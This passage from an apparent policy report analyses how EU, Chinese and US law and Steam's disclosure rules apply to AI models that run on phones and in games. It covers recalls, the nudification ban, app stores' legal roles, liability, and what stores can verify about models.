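The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) also describe cases in which the duty may not apply, and Mayer Brown summarises two of them. One is for technical content that a few professionals use inside a company. The other is for content that people consume in real time, if marking isn't technically feasible and they know that AI made it. The diary's chat would have difficulty qualifying for the second exception if the app saved old conversations.

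### Recalling a model from people's phones

The authorities can order a provider to withdraw an AI system, which stops further supply, or to recall it, which also covers copies already in use. The Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to recall the model.

The Act defines a recall as returning, taking out of service or disabling a system "made available to deployers". Read literally, this definition excludes private phone owners. A court would probably read it more broadly, because under the EU's general law on product checks, which the AI authorities also use, recalls cover products that end users already have.

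Reaching copies on phones that stay offline is a harder problem. The Act doesn't explicitly require the developer to build in a remote off switch. If a general-purpose model were at fault, its maker might not know which apps contained copies, especially if anyone could download the model without registering.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that create child sexual abuse material. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release, the lawmaker Michael McNamara calls this "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". The text is more limited. A company may not put a system on the EU market in either of these cases:

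- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, and the company hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse that it sees or hears about.

The second case matters most for the mixed-purpose apps that the Tech Transparency Project found. A face-swapping app can't escape the ban just because its store page never mentions nudity. But the ban covers only intimate parts and explicit activity, so an app that depicts a woman in a bikini without her consent could remain legal.

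The ban applies whether the model runs on a server or a phone, though the safeguards would differ. The Omnibus's examples include removing sexual images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its results and detecting abuse. A company that runs a system through a website can do all four. The developer of a photo editor that runs on the user's device can do the first three, but has much less ability to detect abuse or correct it later.

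The Omnibus makes some allowance for this. When people get around the safeguards, the company has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and the way it was released, including as open source. A developer could argue that it has no reasonable way to fix copies already on people's phones. The authorities could answer that a developer who knows this should take more care before release, which is the better reading because the law requires the safeguards to prevent such images "reliably".

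The ban on using these systems applies only to deployers who use them to make such material. A teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photo at home for his own purposes probably isn't a deployer, so he wouldn't break the Act, although he might break national criminal law. The company that supplied the app could still be liable.

Eduverse gives the maximum fine for a banned system as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower for a small company. A small developer that earned €500,000 a year could therefore be fined no more than €35,000, which might not deter someone who expected to make a quick profit and close the company. The authorities' power to take the app off the market may matter more.

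### Which rules apply now

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Notices for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes; marking for new systems; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The nudification ban; marking for systems already on the market |
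| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU delayed them through the Omnibus because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, calls the Omnibus "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply".

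The rule for older systems could matter more to the diary's selfie feature than the 16-month delay. If the developer releases the feature before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly after that date. The developer could release it in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and keep offering it for years without meeting those duties.

Replacing the selfie model with a very different one could count as a significant change and end this protection. But the Act doesn't define how different the new model has to be, and the developer would be the first to judge. If the new model came from the developer's server, the authorities might not know about the change.

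## What EU law asks of the app store itself

The AI Act's main duties fall on the companies that make apps and models, but most users get their apps through Apple's or Google's store. What EU law requires of these stores depends on their legal role. A host stores other people's material and usually has to act only once it learns that something is illegal. A distributor, such as a shop, is part of a product's supply chain and has to check certain things before it supplies the product. App stores resemble both, because developers upload the apps but the stores review them, deliver the files and often take the payment.

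### The guidance on medical apps

The clearest precedent is guidance on medical apps from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), which is made up of representatives of all EU countries and chaired by the Commission. An app is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. The group's examples include apps that control insulin pumps or detect skin cancer.

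The guidance isn't binding. It treats the manufacturer's upload as the moment when the app enters the EU market. What the store has to do next depends on how it supplies the app:

| Role | When a store has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | It only connects the manufacturer with the user | Check who the trader is, provide space for the required device information, make best efforts to see that the trader has supplied it, and act on reports of illegal apps |
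| Distributor | It gets the app from the manufacturer and supplies it to the user itself | Check the CE mark (the maker's statement that the product meets EU rules), the paperwork and the instructions, and cooperate with the authorities |
| Importer | It is based in the EU and supplies a non-EU manufacturer's app itself | Similar checks, and also whether the manufacturer has registered the device and appointed an EU representative |

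A store that offers its own medical app is fully part of the supply chain for that app, but it can still be an intermediary for apps offered by others.

The guidance doesn't say which row describes the App Store or Google Play. According to the MDCG, a store becomes a distributor if, for example, it transfers ownership "or other right" to the user. People who download an app get a right to use it, not ownership, so whether the store is a distributor depends largely on who grants that right. The law firm MHC's *MDCG Guidance for Medical Device Software Apps Available Through Online Platforms* says many will see the lack of an explanation as a missed opportunity.

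Advisers have filled the gap in different ways. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-4* (2026), a guide for manufacturers, recommends checking who contracts with the user, grants the licence and receives payment. The law firm Setterwalls (2025) describes an intermediary as a platform that exerts no control over the product. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *New MDCG guidelines put online stores and software developers on the medtech* (2025), says the guidance reinforces platforms' role as "economic operators", the legal term for companies in the supply chain.

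A test based on who licenses the app suggests that Apple is an intermediary, because under Apple's standard licence the right to use another company's app comes from that company. A test based on control makes it harder to classify either store as an intermediary, because Apple can reject a medical app if it doubts the app's accuracy, and Google builds the files that phones install. The licence test fits the guidance better, since the guidance mentions the transfer of rights but not control. Both stores are therefore probably intermediaries for other companies' medical apps, but a court could disagree.

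### A skin app with a local model

Suppose a US company makes an iPhone app that examines photos of moles. A classifier shipped with the app labels each mole "low risk" or "see a doctor". The photos never leave the phone.

The app is a medical device because the company offers it for detecting cancer. EU rules require an outside body to assess most diagnostic software before release. Independent experts would therefore examine the evidence for this classifier before Apple received it, which doesn't happen with the diary's chat model.

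As an intermediary, Apple would have to verify the company's contact details and give it somewhere to enter the device information. As a distributor, Apple would also have to check for the CE mark and its supporting documents. Neither role would require Apple to test whether the classifier recognises melanoma, or whether it works as well on dark skin as on light skin.

Apple's own rules go further. Guideline 1.4.1 lets Apple scrutinise medical apps, and apps that people could use for diagnosis, more closely. Developers have to disclose the data and methods behind any claim about the accuracy of a health measurement, and Apple rejects the app if it can't validate them. Apple also bans apps that claim to measure blood pressure or blood oxygen with the phone's sensors alone. Apps should also remind users to consult a doctor.

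Apple could ask for evidence because the wording on diagnosis clearly covers the app, even if the developer argues that "low risk" is a judgement about a mole and not a measurement. If a regulator has cleared the app, Apple asks the developer to submit a link to the documents.

Under the next rule, 1.4.2, a drug dosage calculator must come from a drug manufacturer, hospital, university, insurer, pharmacy or similar body, or have a regulator's approval. The diary's developer couldn't openly add one. If a new chat model in the diary started recommending doses, Apple could argue that the diary had become a dosage calculator, but it would first have to discover that the model was doing this.

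If the company retrains the classifier and has the app download the new version from the company's server, Apple may never see the file. The medical device rules still apply because, as OpenRegulatory points out, an update to a medical app is a change to a regulated device. The company has to assess the new classifier before release, and the outside body may have to approve a significant change. A dishonest company could skip these steps, and the store page wouldn't show it.

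### What the stores tell users about medical apps

Both stores now label medical devices. In March 2026, Apple announced that product pages in the European Economic Area, the UK and the US would show whether an app is a regulated medical device, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (2026). The rule covers apps in the health, fitness and medical categories. Apple's *Declare regulated medical device status* also includes apps in other categories if their developers say the apps frequently contain medical or treatment information.

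Google announced its "Medical Device" label in Google's *Policy announcement* (2025) and said that it was adopting parts of the MDCG guidance. Its list for developers, in Google's *Provide information for the Health apps declaration form*, follows the group's closely. Apple's form is shorter:

| Information the MDCG lists | Apple's form | Google's form |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's registration number | Yes | Yes |
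| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings | Yes | Yes |
| Link to the instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Unique device identifier | No | Yes |
| Outside body's number and certificate number, where applicable | No | Yes |

Anyone checking a claim, such as a doctor or journalist, could use the missing certificate number to ask the outside body what it had assessed. Neither store asks on its form which model the app contains, or whether the current model is the one the outside body examined.

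The stores also rely on developers to say that an app is a medical device. If the US company described its product as a photo album for moles and dropped the risk labels from its advertising, it might answer "No" when asked whether the app is one. Google's *Health Content and Services* would then require it to state in the description that the app is "not a medical device". Google reviews the health declaration along with the app and can ask the developer of a declared medical device for proof of certification. A reviewer who opened the photo album and saw it grade a mole would have good reason to doubt the disclaimer.

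### Is a store a distributor under the AI Act?

The AI Act defines a distributor as anyone "in the supply chain, other than the provider or the importer", who makes an AI system available on the EU market. Making a system or model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Both definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, and neither mentions app stores.

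An app store fits the literal definition of "distributor" well. Users download the diary app from Apple's or Google's servers, and both companies run their stores as businesses. The law firm Freshfields reads the term as including any person in the supply chain.

But RTR, the Austrian telecoms and media regulator, notes that the Act's terms for supplying a product already existed in EU product law. The medical device rules define a distributor in nearly the same way as the Act does, and the MDCG concluded that a store which only connects manufacturers with users isn't a distributor. If a court read the two laws together, the diary's developer would put the app on the market by uploading it, and the store would be a host.

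The stores could also cite the EU's liability rules for hosts, which the AI Act leaves in place, but those rules only limit when a host is liable for other people's material. They don't settle whether a company that hosts an app also distributes it.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) asks whether platforms that offer AI models, such as Hugging Face, are distributors, and leaves the answer open. One difficulty is that distributors' duties mainly concern AI systems, while these platforms usually offer models. App stores can't use that argument, because an app is a finished product and its AI features are systems.

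Meyers and colleagues also suggest that a platform's duties should depend partly on how much it supervises or selects what it offers. They think it would be strange to treat a simple repository like a commercial platform. On that view, Apple, which describes its store as "highly curated", would have more responsibility than Hugging Face. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run model platforms, were among the paper's supporters, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents.

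The Commission hasn't clearly taken a side on whether an app store is a distributor. In December 2025, it promised to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the AI supply chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The AI Office was still working on guidelines in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Neither Apple nor Google appears to have published a position on the question.

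### What a distributor would have to check

The answer would change less than one might expect, because distributors have detailed duties only for high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24* gives the text. Before supplying such a system, a distributor has to:

1. Check that it has the CE mark.
2. Check that it comes with the EU declaration of conformity and instructions.
3. Check that the provider has put its name and contact details on the system and has a quality management system.
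4. Hold the system back if there is reason to think it breaks the requirements.

If the distributor later concludes that a system it supplied breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure someone else does. If the system is dangerous, it must also tell the provider and the authorities immediately.

If courts decided that Google Play was a distributor, Google would not have to make such checks for the diary's chat model or its text-based mood classifier, because neither is high-risk. It would have to check the version that reads emotions from selfies, but only from December 2027. For the skin app, the duties would start in August 2028 if the app's status as a medical device made it high-risk.

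Even then, Google would mostly be checking documents, and it wouldn't need to run the selfie model or measure its errors. If the developer later replaced that model with one from a private server, Google could say that it never supplied the new file. Google would still have a duty to act on signs of a problem, so it couldn't ignore a credible complaint about the app.

An importer has heavier duties, including checking that the provider has carried out the required assessment. Apple runs the App Store in the EU through an Irish company. If that company were the first to supply a US developer's app in the EU, it could be the importer. Under *Recital 83* of the Act, a company can be both an importer and a distributor. If the developer's upload counts as the first supply, however, the app may have no importer, and nobody in the EU would have to make those checks before release.

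The AI Office has the power to supervise AI in very large platforms. Google Play is one of these platforms, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, so the power would cover a system Google uses to rank apps. It probably doesn't cover every app on sale, because the office would then have to supervise thousands of small developers whom the Act leaves to national authorities.

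### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, already applies to the stores, whether or not they count as distributors. The Commission designated the App Store and Google Play as very large online platforms in April 2023, which gives them extra duties.

Apple accepts only part of that designation. In its *App Store risk assessment report* (2025), Apple says it runs separate stores for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Watch, TV and Vision Pro, and that only the iPhone store should have been designated. If Apple won that argument, the Mac App Store would be exempt from the extra duties.

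**Trader checks.** Stores must verify and display contact details for developers who act as traders. Apple's *Manage European Union Digital Services Act trader requirements* lists these as an address, a phone number and an email address. If the diary's chat model harmed someone, the user would at least know whom to contact. The check covers the developer's identity but not the model.

Stores must also let people report illegal content. A host generally isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but a precise, well-founded report can end that protection unless the host acts quickly. The law doesn't require hosts to monitor everything they store, and they don't lose the protection by checking voluntarily, so Apple doesn't become liable for every app just because it reviews them.

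This procedure became more useful against nudify apps on 2 December 2026, when the AI Act's ban on them took effect. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that the ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A store that continues to offer another company's app may be doing none of these. But the Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content includes information connected with the sale of illegal products, so the app's store page could count as illegal content. Once someone reports a banned app, the store risks liability if it leaves the page up, wherever the model runs.

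If a store learns that a trader has sold an illegal product, it must also tell people in the EU who bought it in the previous six months, provided it has their contact details. This is one of the few duties that could reach people who already have a bad model on their phones. However, the store only has to send a message, and the duty may not cover free apps because it applies to people who "bought" the product.

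At least once a year, very large platforms have to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include illegal content and harm to children, public health and mental well-being, so the duty could cover a problem that breaks no other rule. For example, a single diary app with a chat model that keeps lonely people talking is a matter for its developer, but if hundreds of popular apps had such models, the store might have to treat them as a risk of its own service.

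That gives the Commission its best legal argument for making stores ask about on-device models, because a store can't assess models it doesn't know about. But the duty is broad, so a store could decide that age ratings and a report button were enough, and the Commission would have to show that they weren't.

In October 2025, the Commission asked Apple and Google how their stores apply age ratings and how they manage the risk that users download illegal or harmful apps, such as nudify apps. A request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but the Commission can follow it with a formal investigation, and fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

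### Who pays when an app causes harm

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that enter the EU market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, including AI software that people download. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Harm includes medically recognised damage to mental health, so the directive could apply to a chat model that drives someone into a crisis.

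Developers remain responsible for updates under their control. If the diary's developer released a defective chat model in an update six months later, the developer couldn't escape liability by showing that the original was safe. An app released before the deadline could also come under the new rules if a later update changed it substantially.

Stores are liable only as a fallback, but this could be expensive for those that count as distributors. Suppose the diary's developer is based in the US and has no importer or representative in the EU. A user who suffers harm asks the store to name a responsible company in the EU. If the store is a distributor and can't, within a month, name either such a company or the distributor that supplied it, it may have to pay compensation itself.

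If the store is only a platform, the user must also show that the store presented the app in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe the store, or someone under its control, was providing it. This is hard to prove when the app's page clearly names the developer. Apple or Google could therefore owe a great deal or nothing for the same injury, depending on whether the store counts as only a platform, which no court has yet decided.

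Evidence would be a problem in either case. Courts can order a company to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if it refuses. But the user may need to show which model was on the phone when the harm occurred, and the app store could supply the model file only if the store had delivered it.

### Security rules for software

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost all commercial software that connects to a device or network. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most of the other duties begin in December 2027. The Act exempts medical devices, which have their own rules, so it would cover the diary but not the skin app.

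Distributors must check for a CE mark, inform the manufacturer when they learn of a security flaw, and warn the authorities about serious security risks. It's again unclear whether app stores are distributors. *App stores, distribution platforms and CRA for app devs*, an unofficial guide for developers, says that a store that simply lists an app and handles the transaction might be a distributor under certain conditions. The MDCG describes a similar arrangement as that of an intermediary.

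The Act would help with some model changes. If a criminal broke into the diary developer's server and replaced the chat model, that would be a security incident. If the developer chose to upload a more manipulative model, that model would be just as harmful, but the Act probably wouldn't apply because nobody had attacked anything.

### Safety rules that affect competitors

Apple and Google also have to follow the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can use their control over other businesses. The Act requires Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone. Apple may still take measures against apps that threaten the device or its operating system, but only if those measures are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and Apple can justify them.

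Apple checks apps from other stores through Notarization, which Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes as focused on security, privacy and device integrity. But Apple's April guidelines also apply its rules on medical apps and dosage calculators to these apps. Since a skin app's wrong answer about a mole endangers the user rather than the phone, a rival store could argue that Apple has no right to block the app over its accuracy, and that medical regulators should decide.

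The same argument would limit a future rule on models. Apple could defend scanning every downloaded model for malicious code as a way to protect the device, but it would find it harder to justify testing whether a chat model in an app from another store is too warm toward users. Apple has more freedom inside its own App Store, because the Act requires only that the general conditions for developers be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. A rule that made competitors wait weeks for a model review while Apple updated its own models at will could breach that requirement.

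A developer might also worry about giving Apple or Google a readable copy of a valuable model. The Digital Markets Act prohibits both companies from competing with developers by using non-public data that those developers provide through the store. A store that required a copy of the model for a safety check would have to keep it from the teams building the store's own AI. If it didn't, developers would have legal grounds to complain, though they might struggle to prove what those teams had seen.

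## Stores that ask whether an app uses AI: China and Steam

Chinese law requires app stores to ask whether an app contains an AI model, at least for generative AI, while EU law doesn't clearly require this. Valve, the American company that runs the PC game store Steam, chooses to ask the same question. The Chinese and Steam rules cover what the app or game itself produces, unlike Google Play's AI labels, which cover pictures in a store listing.

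### China's labelling rules

Four Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued the rules in March 2025 with a notice titled *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025). The rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English translation titled *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

Like the EU's rules on marking, China's labeling rules deal mainly with what a model produces. The output must carry a label that users can see or hear, and files must also carry a hidden one in their metadata. The diary app's developer could put a notice on the chat screen or beside each reply. If the user exported a conversation, the file would need the visible label, plus hidden data such as the developer's name or code and a reference number.

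Article 7 requires app stores, when they review an app for publication, to ask the developer whether it provides generative AI services. If it does, the store must "check materials related to the labeling" of what the app generates.

The article doesn't define these materials, so a developer might satisfy it with a few screenshots and a written description. The law firm Rahmat Lim, in *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025), reads it more strictly, as a duty to verify that the app can label its output. A reviewer could do much of this just by opening the diary's chat and looking for the notice. But even the strict reading covers only the label, so the app would pass even if its chat model recommended a dangerous dose of a sleeping pill, as long as the advice was labeled.

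Article 7 also leaves out models that don't generate anything. The diary's mood classifier only picks a word from a list, so a developer who used no other model could answer "no". The developer of an app that estimates people's ages from the camera feed, as TikTok's app did, could also answer "no".

Reports on how well the rules work are mixed. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a senior official at the internet regulator says large platforms complied quickly and disinformation has less room to spread. He also says the rules combine users' declarations with the platforms' own checks and don't make detecting AI content mandatory. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, written almost ten months after the rules took effect, describes them as stricter on paper than the EU's but questions whether they work in practice. Both sources focus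 on labels for content, so they offer little evidence on how carefully app stores ask whether an app uses AI.

### Filing with the regulator

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 also require some providers of generative AI to deal with the government directly. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, the lawyers 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023) explain that a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. It must also follow procedures for changing or cancelling the filing. The labelling rules require providers to include their labelling materials when they file.

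Filing could help with two of the problems that Apple and Google face. A store can ask for proof of the filing, so it doesn't have to rely only on the developer's description of the app. If replacing a chat model counts as a change to the filing, the regulator should learn about the new model even if the store doesn't. But neither step guarantees that anyone tests the model on a phone.

Stores have removed apps that lacked the necessary permits. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, the operator of a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The lawyers don't name the company, but they quote its notice to developers, in which it said their apps were associated with ChatGPT and lacked the licences needed to operate in China, and advised them to consult professionals.

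The company could enforce this rule without studying any model, because it only had to recognise that an app offered ChatGPT and check whether the developer had a licence. Apps that advertise a famous cloud service are easy to find. A diary app that runs an unnamed model on the phone would be harder to spot, especially if the developer had answered "no" to the store's question.

### Does a model on the phone count as a service?

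It's unclear whether China's rules cover a model that runs only on the user's device. The labelling rules apply to online information services that fall under one of three earlier sets of rules. One of these, the *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), covers the use of "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media) to provide internet information services in China.

The diary's developer could argue that an offline chat isn't an internet service, because no messages travel over the internet and the developer never sees them. A regulator could reply that the developer offers the app to the public online, delivers the model over the internet and can replace it the same way. The regulator's argument seems stronger for the diary, whose chat model comes from the developer's server, than for an app that ships with its model and never goes online. There appears to be no published decision on this.

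The filing requirement is even less likely to apply, because a diary app's replies normally reach only one person and so have little influence on public opinion. It would be more likely to apply to an app that used a local model to write social media posts.

Even if the rules apply, one of them is hard to follow without a server. A provider may give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it, but the provider must explain the user's responsibilities and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The diary's logs would be on the phone, outside the developer's control, as with logging under the AI Act.

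Under Article 7, stores have to ask only about "services", so a developer who believes that an offline model isn't a service can honestly answer "no". Stores could instead ask every developer whether the app generates content and, if so, where the model runs, without waiting for a court to decide whether offline models count as services.

### Age checks in the United States

Several US states have also given app stores legal duties concerning users' ages. The Texas law requires stores to verify ages and link children's accounts to a parent's, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. Children need a parent's permission to download apps or buy things in them, and developers have to give their apps age ratings. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Supreme Court left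 the law in force while the case continues in the lower courts, without deciding whether it is constitutional. Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have similar laws, and Alabama's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). None of the main duties in these laws involves asking whether an app contains an AI model. A store could therefore know that the diary's user is 14 and has a parent's permission without knowing that the app will download a chat model.

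### Steam's disclosure form

Valve began asking about AI in January 2024. It said the new policy would let it release "the vast majority of games" that use the technology, according to PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*. Developers answer the questions in a form that they complete before Valve reviews the game. Valve's *Content Survey*, its guide to the form, distinguishes two kinds of content:

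- **Pre-generated content** is anything the developer makes with AI tools before release, such as artwork or recorded voices. Valve reviews it in the same way as other content.
- **Live-generated content** is anything that AI creates while someone is playing, such as a character's replies. The developer must also describe the "guardrails" that stop the AI from producing illegal content.

The second category is more useful for overseeing on-device models. A picture that AI made before release stays the same for every player, so a reviewer can look at it. But a character that uses a language model can give a reply that nobody has seen before, whether the model runs on a server or on the player's computer.

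Valve doesn't allow adults-only sexual content that AI generates during play, because it considers the legal risks and the risks to customers too great. If other content generated during play is illegal, players can report it with a button in Steam's overlay, which opens on top of the game. Unlike the reporting feature that Google Play requires, this button belongs to the store, so a developer can't leave it out or ignore the reports. But the button might be of little use if a character encouraged a player to harm themselves, because that content might not be illegal.

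In January 2026 Valve rewrote the form to focus on content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Developers must also declare AI content in their marketing and on the store page, and must still say whether the game generates content during play. Valve told them it was not mainly interested in "efficiency gains" from AI tools, such as programs that help write code.

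### Games with a model on the player's computer

Some Steam games already run language models locally. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Millennium Whisper and the case for ethical, on-device AI in games* describes *Millennium Whisper*, a dating game from the British studio Parable, as the first Steam game to run a language model entirely on the player's device.

Another is *AI Society*, in which the player watches AI characters live in a town. According to its Steam page, the game uses Ollama, a program for downloading and running language models, and needs no internet connection. Players choose from two sizes of Meta's Llama model and a small version of Google's Gemma. The page recommends the larger Llama model for the best characters and says the smaller one can run on almost anything.

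That choice makes the game harder to review. The larger Llama model has about eight times as many parameters as the smaller one, so the two may respond quite differently to the same instructions. A reviewer would have to test the developer's safeguards with all three models to know whether they work for every player. If Ollama downloads the chosen model from Ollama's website, Valve might never have a copy of the file.

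A model can also come with the game, which gives the store a copy. The developer of the game *HexJudge* writes in *Embedding a local LLM directly into an indie interrogation game* that the weights take up more than 5 GB, more than most of the other content combined. The weights alone would exceed Google Play's 4 GB limit for an app.

Customers can learn more about a local model from Steam's disclosures than from Apple's or Google's privacy labels, which can leave it out. The Steam page *Tryll Assistant* describes a program that answers questions about other games. Under the heading for AI-generated content, its developers say they install open-source AI models on the user's device. Valve doesn't seem to require this disclosure, but developers can include it in a free-text answer.

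### How many games disclose AI

The number of disclosures has grown quickly. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* gives these figures from SteamDB, a website that tracks Steam's catalogue:

| Year of release | Games released | Games that disclose AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% |

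The share was even higher in recent months. In a community analysis of 63,600 releases, 49.9% of the games released in October 2026 disclosed using AI, up from 1.7% in January 2024, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026).

Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules* reports that nearly 8,000 games released in the first half of 2025 disclosed AI use, which is more than SteamDB counts for the whole year. The higher figure may include games that were already on Steam.

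All these numbers depend on what developers declare, so they could miss many games. They also don't show how many games contain a language model, because a game with one AI-generated background counts the same as a game with 20 improvising characters. 松本 (2026) reports in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* that art is the most common use of AI in the October figures.

### Do the labels inform players or stigmatise games?

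Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, is the best-known critic of Steam's labels. In November 2025 he argued that they make no sense for game stores because developers will use AI in nearly all future games. In June 2026 he called them a "Scarlet Letter" that makes it much harder for a game to succeed (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). Epic runs a game store that competes with Steam and had no comparable label in November 2025.

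Supporters say players have a right to know. Mike Bithell, a game developer, called the case for keeping customers less informed "a wild stance", according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). In a survey of games workers, 88.4% said Valve should require developers to declare any use of generative AI, and almost half disagreed with its decision to narrow the form in January, according to PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think*.

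Chen (2026), in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*, reports that games with AI labels have fewer positive reviews on average than other games. This doesn't show that the label causes the difference, because developers who make a game in a weekend may be more likely to use AI, and their games would probably get poor reviews with or without a label. Some very successful games also disclose AI, including *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27*. To measure the label's effect, someone would have to compare similar games with and without it, or show two groups of players the same store page and include the label for only one group.

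Sweeney is right that a simple "uses AI" label becomes less useful to players as more games carry it, but that is a reason to make the label more detailed rather than remove it. It matters to a parent whether developers used AI to make the scenery or the game uses it to talk to their child, and it matters to someone with an old computer whether the game needs to run a large model. Valve's form already asks developers to distinguish content made with AI in advance from content generated during play. Valve could give live-generated content a separate label and let customers filter by it.

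### What the stores can check

Valve collects the forms and also reviews each game. Its *Review Process* guide explains that reviewers install the game on a wiped computer, play it and compare it with the store page. In November 2026, Valve said reviewers also check whether the developer has properly disclosed the use of AI. The guide doesn't describe any test of model files.

| What the developer tells the store | What a reviewer could check | What the store takes on trust |
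|---|---|---|
| In China, the app generates content | Whether the output has a label, and whether the developer has filed | Whether the app uses the model in the filing |
| In China, the app doesn't generate content | Whether any visible feature does | Whether a hidden or later feature will |
| On Steam, AI made some of the artwork | Whether the pictures show obvious signs of AI | Which pictures AI made |
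| On Steam, a model writes dialogue during play | Whether the safeguards stop a few bad requests | Whether they work in long or unusual conversations |

A "no" is the hardest answer to check. If a game's developer says that a person drew all the artwork, a reviewer may have no way to prove otherwise. Developers also have a reason to say "no" in both systems, because a "yes" can bring extra paperwork in China and put off customers on Steam. To get honest answers, a store needs to find some false ones and penalise the developers who gave them.

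A live model is easier to notice than AI artwork. A reviewer who types an odd question and gets a fluent, relevant reply can be fairly sure that a language model wrote it. If the replies continue offline, the model is local. The model's safeguards are much harder to judge. Valve asks developers for save files or special versions of a game that let reviewers reach particular content quickly. A save file can take a reviewer to the right character, but it can't bring up the one reply in 10,000 that breaks the law. Notebookcheck's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* (2026) notes that nobody can fully review content generated live in advance, and that Valve may remove a game whose developer fails to control it.

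Reviewers also have little time. The 2026 figures average about 88 new games a day. In November, Valve said reviews were taking up to 12 business days, partly because it had to review many submissions more than once (Kerr, 2026, *Valve says Steam reviews are taking 12 business days*). Testing every live model thoroughly would lengthen the wait, so Valve would probably have to concentrate on games that children play or that many people buy.

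Steam has less control over changes after release. An older copy of the *Review Process* guide said that developers could update an approved game as often as they liked without another review. The November 2026 version omits that sentence but doesn't describe a review for updates either. To change an answer on the AI form after approval, a developer has to contact Steam support, explain what has changed and tell testers how to find it.

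This lets Valve look at a newly added chatbot, but only if the developer reports it. If the game already had a chatbot, the developer could replace the model and the answers on the form might still be accurate. Players would still read on the store page that a language model writes the dialogue, and they might see the same description of the safeguards even if nobody had tested them on the new model.

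## What a store would need to check a model

Steam and China's app stores ask developers about AI, but they mostly have to trust the answers. To check the models, a store would need to know which ones an app uses, recognise the approved files, test them and find out when they change. It would also need a way to stop a bad model already on people's phones. No major store appears to do all of this, but engineers and medical regulators have developed many of the methods it would need.

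### A list of each app's models

Software companies often keep machine-readable lists of the parts in their products, so they can quickly find every product with a faulty part. Two common formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models.

An example CycloneDX entry for a text-to-speech model gives the model's name, version and task, and names the older model its maker started from. SPDX has fields for a model's limitations, the measures its maker used to test it, and a safety risk assessment. CycloneDX is an official Ecma International standard, *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

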